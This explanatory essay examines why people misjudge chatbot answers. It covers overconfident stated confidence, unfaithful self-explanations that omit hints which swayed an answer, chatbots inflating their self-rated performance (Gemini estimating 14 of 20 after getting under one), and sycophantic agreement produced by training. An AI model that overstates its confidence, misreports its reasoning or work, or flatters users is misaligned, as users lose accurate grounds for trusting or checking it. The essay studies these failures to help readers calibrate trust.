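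As signs of accuracy, confident wording and self-explanation depend on how people recall things. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) explains that people judge their own certainty partly by how easily an answer comes to mind. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel, 2025), Oppenheimer adds that listeners also notice a furrowed brow or a slow reply. Chatbots give fewer such cues. A language model produces a sentence about an obscure bridge by the same process as one about the Golden Gate Bridge, and an exact date is no harder for it to produce than a vague one.

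### How post-training affects confidence

Models can write "I'm not sure", but post-training influences whether they do so at the right times. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Average accuracy rose from 68% before post-training to 73% for the finished models in chat format, but the models' confidence became a worse guide to when they were right. Expected calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 6 percentage points to 22.

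One explanation, from research cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, is that the programs that score answers during post-training tend to give confident answers higher scores, even when those answers are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that post-training may also teach models to write more convincingly than their accuracy justifies, because people who rate answers prefer long, detailed explanations.

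### How well readers judge an answer from its wording

Steyvers and colleagues tested this on readers in a January 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific, showed each person 40 answers from a language model, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

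In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how confident the wording was. The table shows the expected calibration error in percentage points, where lower is better, and the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones.

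| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's internal confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error: readers, default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| AUC: model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC: readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

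With default explanations, readers' calibration error was 14 to 16 points larger than the model's on the multiple-choice questions, mainly because readers overestimated the model's accuracy. On the trivia questions, it was only about two points larger. But readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones in all three cases, and the gap between readers and the model on this measure (the discrimination gap) was largest for GPT-4o, at 0.19. People who thought they knew more about a subject were not clearly better at judging the answers.

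The researchers chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence, which made them harder than usual for these models. Only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, whereas GPT-4o got 85% right in a broader sample of trivia questions. Some of the overconfidence may come from participants expecting a more ordinary mix of questions, but that would not explain why they were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

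Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging which answers to doubt. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence level, in about nine words. Readers' AUC, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest.

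The last part of the study tested what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants had seen "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" versions regardless of that confidence, so the researchers kept only the ratings where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" when internal confidence was 65% or less, and "sure" when it was above 75%. Both gaps narrowed for all three models.

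This was a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot that adjusted its wording this way. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which probably overstates the improvement a little. But when they averaged the GPT-3.5 results over all the cut-offs they tried, readers still did better than with the default explanations. Their calibration error was 20.3 points and their AUC was 0.65.

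Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help participants choose more accurate answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could suspect an answer was wrong but lacked the knowledge to choose a better one. People who can look things up may benefit more from knowing when to doubt the model.

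### Whether newer models express uncertainty better

Researchers have since tested the stated confidence of newer models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, how likely their answers were to be right. The models were 88% confident on average and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on hard tasks such as logic puzzles and underconfident on easier ones such as science trivia. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of success, but the true chance was about 10%. Their confidence fell on harder questions, but not by enough, so users should trust it least when a question is difficult.

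The best models of early 2026 did fairly well on *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Nobody could answer some of these without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each answer received a penalty equal to the squared difference between the model's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 if the model was 90% sure of it and about 0.06 if it was 25% sure. Guessing at random among the four options, with a stated confidence of 25%, gives an average penalty of 0.1875.

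Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and being honest about it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged a much worse 0.367. A user who switches to a cheaper or faster version of a familiar chatbot may therefore find that its stated confidence is much less reliable.

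The most recent test also found large differences between companies' models. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was about 98% confident on average but right only about 82% of the time. For Anthropic's Fable 5, confidence nearly matched accuracy on one version of the test and was slightly too high on the other. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, so these figures did little to show which answers to check.

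Words for probability can be less reliable than percentages. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models by giving them simulated predictions, such as the chance of a flood, and having them choose among phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but their phrases did not reliably become stronger as the probability rose. They did even worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was. Supplying the key figures in the prompt did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4.

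### People and chatbots judging their own performance

Cash and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, compared people with free chatbots in five studies between 2023 and 2025. The tasks were predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners, identifying sketches, answering trivia questions and answering questions about life at an unnamed university. In the last three studies, people and chatbots estimated their scores before the main task and again after it, without seeing their actual scores in between. The second estimate therefore shows what they could learn from doing the task alone.

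The sketches produced the most striking result. The figures are averages out of 20.

| | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

People's second estimates were slightly more accurate than their first, while both chatbots became more overconfident. On average, Gemini identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches, then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

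The other results were more mixed than this table suggests. On the trivia questions, people became underconfident after the task, and their second estimates were no more accurate than their first. Claude Haiku's second estimates were more accurate than its first in both studies that included it, while Claude Sonnet's improved in one study and worsened in the other. In 24 comparisons of how close overall estimates were to actual scores, the chatbots were more accurate than people in 13, equally accurate in four and less accurate in seven. Cash and colleagues conclude that chatbots' confidence judgments are about as accurate as people's.

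Users still can't interpret a person's self-assessment and a chatbot's in the same way. A person's doubts after a difficult task often come from noticing where it went badly. The ChatGPT and Gemini results show that a chatbot can do a task badly and then give a higher estimate of its performance, so its favorable rating of finished work is poor evidence that the work is good.

### Conversational style and false health claims

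A friendly, personal tone can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) randomly assigned 477 people to a more or a less conversational version of an AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

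Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The researchers' explanation is that a conversational style makes people less likely to think of the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. Participants therefore had one less reason to doubt the information, even though an assistant's style is unrelated to the evidence for a medical claim.

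The study also compared four verification designs: no option, a small warning icon, a button that participants had to click before continuing, and a button they could choose to click. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the information, and nearly half of those given the choice did so. Those who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so their results are harder to interpret than those of people who had to click.

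All the information in the experiment was false, so lower trust was always an improvement. The experiment could not show whether the buttons would also make people doubt correct answers, which a good check should make them trust more.

### Asking "are you sure?" or "why did you say that?"

When people doubt a chatbot's answer, many ask the chatbot about it. The reply can be useful, but it is also generated and can also be wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT said, when asked, that an invented case was real. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, not how often people who express it are right.

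A model asked whether its own answer is correct may also say "yes" too often. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how likely answers were to be correct, presenting the same answers either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured it. The experiment did not test repeated challenges from a user, which may lead a model to back down from a correct answer.

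Whether a chatbot's explanation reflects what actually drove its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness, is a separate question from whether the answer is right. Suppose the woman who takes warfarin asks why the chatbot recommended the standard dose of ibuprofen, and it replies that she mentioned no other medicines. That explanation could be faithful, but the dose would still be wrong for her. The explanation would also be very useful, because it reveals an assumption she knows to be false.

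### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Researchers test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by giving the model a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

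Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which the models' explanations acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from about 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best. The rate was only 54% when the hint was the user's preferred answer, so if a person includes an opinion in a question, the explanation may not mention that it influenced the answer.

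The models also mentioned hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers, so users who read only the answer would miss most of them. The exact rates are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

Hints on multiple-choice questions may also make stated reasoning look worse than it is on other tasks, because a model can adopt a suggested option without writing anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer, so a long explanation does not prove that every step mattered.

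A second kind of test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. For example, a model might judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain why. Other models then predicted its judgment of a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. Explanations reduced the number of wrong predictions by 11% to 37%. If 30 of every 100 predictions were wrong without an explanation, a reduction of one third would leave 20 wrong.

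A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about how the model makes decisions. But 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, were so misleading that every model trying to predict the next answer got it wrong.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded reasonable but did not account for both choices, and a user who saw only the first answer could not have noticed this.

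The predictors in that study were AI models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that people also predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions more accurately after reading its reasoning. Being able to predict a chatbot's next answer is useful for understanding it, but a user can correctly predict an answer that is wrong.

### When confidence and self-checks do help

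Models' internal probabilities contain more information about accuracy than their wording usually conveys. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), all the models stated high confidence whether they were right or wrong, but their internal probabilities were more often high for right answers than for wrong ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal substantially improved calibration. Developers could use such methods to give users better warnings, but people using an ordinary chatbot cannot see these internal signals.

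Non-experts can, however, ask the same question again in a new chat and check whether the answers agree. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, having GPT-5 decline to answer whenever two attempts disagreed raised the share of its answers that were right from about 53% to 75%. About a quarter of the answers that agreed were still wrong.

Models can also check their own answers. In the trivia experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4o's internal confidence, measured by having it judge its own answers, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But a user who asks a chatbot whether its answer is true sees only a "yes" or "no", whether the underlying probability is 55% or 99%.

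In the experiment on models' own answers, calibration improved when the researchers presented an answer as the user's. This suggests that a person could get a better estimate of whether a claim is correct by pasting it into a new chat and asking how likely it is to be correct. However, the researchers tested six open-weight models, not the large commercial chatbots most people use, and a second chat can still repeat the original error.

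### What a user can infer from each cue

| Cue | Reasonable inference |
|---|---|
| Fluent, detailed or friendly wording | Very little about accuracy, though details give the user specific claims to look up |
| High stated confidence | Little, unless this model's confidence has proved reliable on similar questions |
| Low stated confidence | The answer needs checking before the user acts on it |
| "Yes, I'm sure" | Not enough to replace a check when the stakes are high |
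| An explanation of the answer | Which facts and assumptions to check, but not that the answer is right |
| Different answers in new chats | At least one is wrong or incomplete |
| The same answer in new chats | Somewhat more likely to be right, but the answers may share an error |

Low confidence deserves more attention than high confidence, but chatbots seldom express it. In *Performance of the Large Language Models* (2025), four AI systems each answered 237 questions from China's nursing licence exam and rated their confidence. Only 28 of their 948 answers were rated below 8, and 18 of those (64%) were wrong, compared with 22% of the other 920. Low-rated answers were nearly three times as likely to be wrong, but a nurse who checked only those would have caught 18 errors and missed 206.

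## Misjudging what models can do, and leaving good help unused

Users can't check everything, so they also decide what to check based on which subjects they think a chatbot is good at. They usually infer this from what they have seen it do or read about it. This inference works well for people, since a colleague who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill. It is less reliable for language models, which can succeed at a task people find hard and still fail at one people find easy.

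### Uneven ability in November 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI proof of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that since the late 1970s researchers had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, too, the permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus, which makes it far harder to calculate. For a 60-by-60 grid, the determinant takes about 72,000 multiplications by the standard method, while the best known methods for the permanent take roughly a billion billion steps. The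 new proofs establish that, however cleverly the additions and multiplications are arranged, the number needed to calculate the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Readers can therefore accept them without deciding whether to trust the models that wrote them, which they can rarely do with a chatbot's answer.

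Models' ability also varies by task within a single profession. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own use of AI agents. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents working without human help succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A researcher who had seen an agent do the first task well would be wrong to expect similar success at the second.

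### The voting-answer test

Most people need only a few minutes on an official website to find out when voter registration closes. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions that voters commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% contained an error that could have led a voter to, for example, miss a deadline or skip a required step.

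Claude's answers to the voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Claude, which had the highest error rate, is made by Anthropic, the company that released the first proof of VP ≠ VNP.

McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported the findings for National Public Radio (NPR), and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had done part of the testing through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's responses there with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI objected that "the experiment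 described" had set out to elicit a particular response. The company seems to have been referring to a separate test, in which NPR reporters pressed chatbots for lists of candidates to vote for.

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the ballot at addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and 48% of the time, the chatbots failed to give the congressional district for an address. Many errors came from cited websites that seemed to have been made with help from AI.

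This is partly because a program can check answers in mathematics, so developers can reward correct ones directly, while voting rules give models much less to learn from. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that deadlines, polling places and candidates differ among 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and change with every election. The right answer may appear on one county's web page, among many pages about other places and earlier years. The question seems easy because a person reading that page needs no special ability to answer it.

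Still, about 86% of the answers in the October sample contained no such error, and the published results do not measure how often voters go wrong when they use a search engine or ask a neighbour. Refusing to answer also has a drawback, since voters don't get the help they asked for. In the same study, the products returned a refusal, an error message or nothing for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

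### How people generalise from one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people form these expectations. They showed participants a question that a model or a person had answered rightly or wrongly, then asked whether the same model or person would get a different question right. They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. Participants generalised consistently enough for a program to learn to predict their judgements. However, they were much better at predicting how other people would do than how models would.

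The researchers then worked out how well each model would do if people used it only where they expected it to succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than simpler ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Of 100 questions, 50 look easy to people and 50 look hard.

| | Right on easy-looking questions (of 50) | Right on hard-looking questions (of 50) | Right overall |
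|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 49 | 15 | 64% |
| Newer model | 45 | 40 | 85% |

The older model soon fails at something hard, so its users learn to ask it only questions that look easy, and they get 49 right answers and one wrong one. The newer model does so well on hard questions that its users ask it everything, and they get 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones. That is 36 more right answers and 14 more errors. The better model therefore leaves its users worse off if an error does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

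GPT-4 is now an old model, so the 2024 results are out of date for particular products, but the reasoning still holds wherever models make errors in places people do not expect. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for it. Newer models in the families tested gave more right answers, but users could not count on them to be right at any level of difficulty, even the lowest. They also gave more wrong answers, often plausible ones, because they attempted many questions that earlier versions would have avoided. Models did fail more often on questions that people found harder, but users could not rely on a question's difficulty to decide when checking was unnecessary.

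Misplaced generalisation can also make people trust a model too little. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux found that people treat a model's failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence that it is bad at everything, and its success on a task humans find hard as strong evidence that it is good at everything. In their field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, among equally unhelpful answers, those less like what a person might have said reduced trust more and made people less likely to use the chatbot again. So a parent who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may stop asking it about fevers, although the two tasks have almost nothing in common.

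*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which some consultants at Boston Consulting Group were given access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, they completed 12% more work than consultants without it, worked 25% faster, and produced better results. On one task chosen because the model was likely to get it wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Consultants who refused to use GPT-4 at all would have avoided that loss but missed the gains on the other 18 tasks.

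### Doctors who gained little from GPT-4

Chatbot researchers have studied people who follow wrong answers more than people who fail to use right ones, perhaps because there is someone to blame when a person follows advice and the outcome is bad. But a missed diagnosis does the same harm whether the doctor accepted a wrong suggestion or ignored a correct one.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to work through written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. Lin reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher than doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had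 GPT-4 therefore got about an eighth of the improvement it might have given them.

Undertrust is one explanation, since a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may read a different one as the model's mistake. Another is that the doctors had to decide what to ask, whereas the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully written prompt. A doctor who typed in a short question, as if using a search engine, never saw the answer that scored so well and so could not have rejected it.

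A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring, but the clinician and the model first assessed each case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Lin reports that clinicians scored 82% to 85% this way, against 75% with conventional resources. This gain of seven to ten points compares with a gain of two points when clinicians were simply given access to the model.

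Lin concludes that the workflow made the difference, since the model had not changed. But the new workflow made several improvements at once, giving the model the full case, showing its assessment to every clinician, and setting out the two opinions so that a disagreement was hard to overlook. The scores don't show how much each of these helped, or whether the clinicians trusted the model any more than before. The result may still be good news in practice, because the order of work is probably easier to change than doctors' beliefs about AI. Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's job, such as noticing that a patient looks ill, so GPT-4's lead over the doctors applies to reasoning from a prepared summary.

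### What patients left out and what they did not take up

In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, models named a relevant condition for about 95% of the scenarios when given the full text, but in only around 70% of conversations with participants. Distrust cannot explain the drop, because participants had nothing to accept or reject until a model named a condition. Some of the drop came from participants leaving out symptoms, and some from models misreading or mishandling what participants did say.

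Only about a third of participants' final answers included a relevant condition. Even if every participant who answered correctly got the answer from the chatbot, about half of its correct suggestions still went unused.

A rough calculation suggests that participants lost more by not taking up correct suggestions than by describing the scenarios imperfectly. If they had described every scenario perfectly but still taken up only half of the correct suggestions, they would have been right at most about half of the time. If they had taken up every correct suggestion without describing the scenarios any better, they would have been right about 70% of the time.

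Distrust is not the only possible reason participants left suggestions unused. Replies often named more than one condition, and participants with no medical knowledge had to choose among them. Others may have skimmed a long answer or failed to recognise a technical name. Blanchard and colleagues observe that the trial measured reliance but not scepticism, so it cannot show how many people saw the right answer and disbelieved it.

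More trust would not have fully solved the problem either. Participants also had to say what kind of care they would seek, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. The models chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, even when given the full scenario, and participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. Someone who always followed the models would have named more conditions correctly but still often chosen the wrong kind of care. On both questions, people who used a chatbot did no better than people who used their usual methods at home, such as a search engine.

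### Three beliefs that keep people from good help

The belief that a language model is "just autocomplete" is the one of Lin's six misconceptions most likely to lead to undertrust. The description is nearly accurate, since even a finished chatbot produces its text one token at a time. People usually conclude from it that a model cannot reason and that its answers to difficult questions are worthless. But the description applies equally to the models that proved VP ≠ VNP and the chatbots that gave wrong registration deadlines, so it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt.

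It also leaves out the rest of the product. Lin cites PaperQA2, a system in which a language model finds and reads whole scientific papers before answering. On difficult questions about the scientific literature, 85.2% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. Lin also warns against the opposite error, in which people who think of a model as a human-like mind take one impressive demonstration as proof that it is consistently competent.

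Nobody knows how much undertrust the slogan causes. In the Searchlight survey, 28% of Americans said that chatbots guess the next words, but there are no reports on whether those people were more likely to reject correct answers. Some people keep doubting whatever the evidence. Aaronson predicted that many would deny the proof of VP ≠ VNP despite the Lean versions, and would seize on details such as a piece of unused code.

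Outdated experience is probably a more common cause. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. A researcher who tried one two-to-four-hour task in March had about a 77% chance of seeing it fail. If they formed an opinion from that failure and never tried again, they would have been far too pessimistic by October. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures do not measure improvement in the models alone.

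Undertrust of this kind tends to last because people who stop using chatbots don't see the evidence that would correct it. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 has no occasion to notice that they have improved, whereas someone who relies on them too much will sooner or later learn of an error from a colleague or an unexpected bill. Trust based on good experiences can also become outdated, for example when a company replaces a model or a user switches to a cheaper version, but that user at least keeps seeing new answers.

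The label on an answer can also put people off. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed more than 2,000 people medical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI system, or a doctor using AI. The text was the same under each label. People found it less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, and were somewhat less willing to follow it.

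The content of the advice could not explain the penalty. A label can be useful, because a doctor is accountable for advice in a way that software is not, and a reader who can't judge the content may reasonably consider that. It is harder to justify rating an answer that a doctor has reviewed below one that a doctor wrote alone. A penalty that applies equally to right and wrong answers also doesn't help readers tell them apart.

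### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists were studying how people treat advice from computers long before chatbots, and two well-known sets of experiments seem to contradict each other.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as students' performance on a business course. Participants could tie their pay to either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts, and so make some errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They forgave human errors more readily than the model's.

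Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, had people make an estimate, showed them some advice and let them revise. They measured how far people moved as a share of the distance to the advice. Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 70 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 75 has moved halfway. People moved further when they thought the same advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. National security professionals were an exception, giving the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and making less accurate estimates as a result.

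The experiments differ in what participants had seen. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, people had no record of the algorithm's mistakes, so they may have relied on a general belief that computers are good with numbers. In *Algorithm Aversion*, people lost confidence after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Preferences also depend on the task. Qin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 163 studies for *AI aversion or appreciation?* and concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for a personalized answer. Otherwise they tend to prefer a human. This fits the British survey, in which far fewer people trusted chatbots on relationships than on public services.

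Neither result applies directly to chatbots. The participants who turned against the statistical model could see each error because they learned the true outcome, whereas a chatbot's user often never learns that an answer was wrong. If people lose trust only over errors they notice, a silly mistake about a familiar subject will reduce their trust in a chatbot more than a serious one about tax law that they miss. Trust could fall a lot without becoming any more accurate, and the same person could show aversion on a subject she knows well and appreciation on one she doesn't. She needs nearly the opposite, since she is best able to catch errors in subjects she knows.

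It may therefore be more useful to ask whether people take advice from AI at the right times than whether they like it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse, as it did with GPT-4 and the doctors. This may be because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. The experiments cover many kinds of AI, mostly simpler than current chatbots, so the average may not hold today.

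### When refusing a correct answer is reasonable

People have to decide whether to accept an answer before they know if it is correct, so it is unfair to judge the decision only by how it turned out. It is sometimes sensible to reject an answer that turns out to be correct.

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, with w and r again the harms from acting on a wrong answer and from rejecting a right one. Accepting the answer does less expected harm than rejecting it when (1 − p) × w is smaller than p × r, or equivalently when p is above w/(w + r). If acting on a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. ChatGPT was right about nine times in ten in the voting test, so with those stakes a voter would do better not to accept its answer about a deadline until she had checked it, even though it was probably correct. If rejecting a right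 answer is twice as bad as acting on a wrong one, as with the phone setting, the threshold falls to a third, and it would be a mistake to reject an answer that is 90% likely to be right.

The harm from a refusal depends on what the person does next. The voter who opens the county's website loses a few minutes. Someone who has no doctor to call and no reliable page to read may be left to guess, which can do serious harm.

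People also refuse a model's help for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A student may want to solve the problem herself, and a lawyer may need an opinion from someone who can be held responsible for it. Correcting their beliefs about how often chatbots err would not, and should not, change these decisions.

Whether to act on a doubtful answer also depends on what it recommends. Suppose the woman who takes warfarin mentions it this time, and the chatbot tells her to avoid ibuprofen. Even if she doubts the answer, she can leave the tablets in the box and put up with a sore knee until she asks her pharmacist in the morning. If the chatbot had told her that ibuprofen was fine, the same doubt would have been a reason not to take it.

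## Taking agreement for independent judgement and the chatbot for a person

People also ask chatbots whether opinions they already hold are right. A man who has quarrelled with his sister might describe the argument and ask if he treated her fairly. If the chatbot says he did, he will probably feel more sure of it, as he would if a sensible colleague had said so. But the colleague might have told him he was wrong, and how much the chatbot's agreement should reassure him depends on whether it could have done so too.

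### Why training produces agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user whatever the merits. Researchers measure it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views and failing to question how they frame a request for advice. A model can even flatter a user by contradicting them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

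A model that changes its answer may be responding to new information rather than being sycophantic. If the woman with the sore knee says that she takes warfarin, the chatbot should change its advice, because she has supplied a new fact. If she says only that she is sure ibuprofen is fine, it has no reason to. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes telling these two kinds of change apart as a central difficulty in studying sycophancy.

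Post-training can reward agreement even if nobody wants it to. In an invented example, raters compare pairs of replies to mistaken users, where one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. The raters know enough to choose the correction for 20% of the questions, and for the other 80% they choose the agreeable reply 70% of the time. The agreeable reply is chosen in 56% of the comparisons (0.8 × 0.7), so training makes agreement more likely. Fortune (2026) quotes a 2024 Anthropic paper that found that sycophancy is a general behaviour of AI assistants, probably driven in part by people preferring sycophantic replies.

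### What agreement is worth

Suppose a tenant is 60% sure that her lease allows a dog. She asks an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time. Of 100 tenants in her position, 60 are right, and the adviser agrees with 48 of them. The other 40 are wrong, and the adviser agrees with eight of them. So 48 of the 56 tenants the adviser agrees with are right, and if the adviser agrees with her, she should be about 86% sure.

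A chatbot that agrees with everyone would tell all 100 tenants they are right, although only 60 are. Its agreement should leave her confidence that she is right at 60%. The table also includes a chatbot that automatically agrees half the time and otherwise judges as well as the adviser.

| Source of the second opinion | Chance she is right if it agrees | Chance she is right if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
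| Independent adviser | 86% | 27% |
| Chatbot that automatically agrees half of the time | 69% | 27% |
| Chatbot that always agrees | 60% | It never disagrees |

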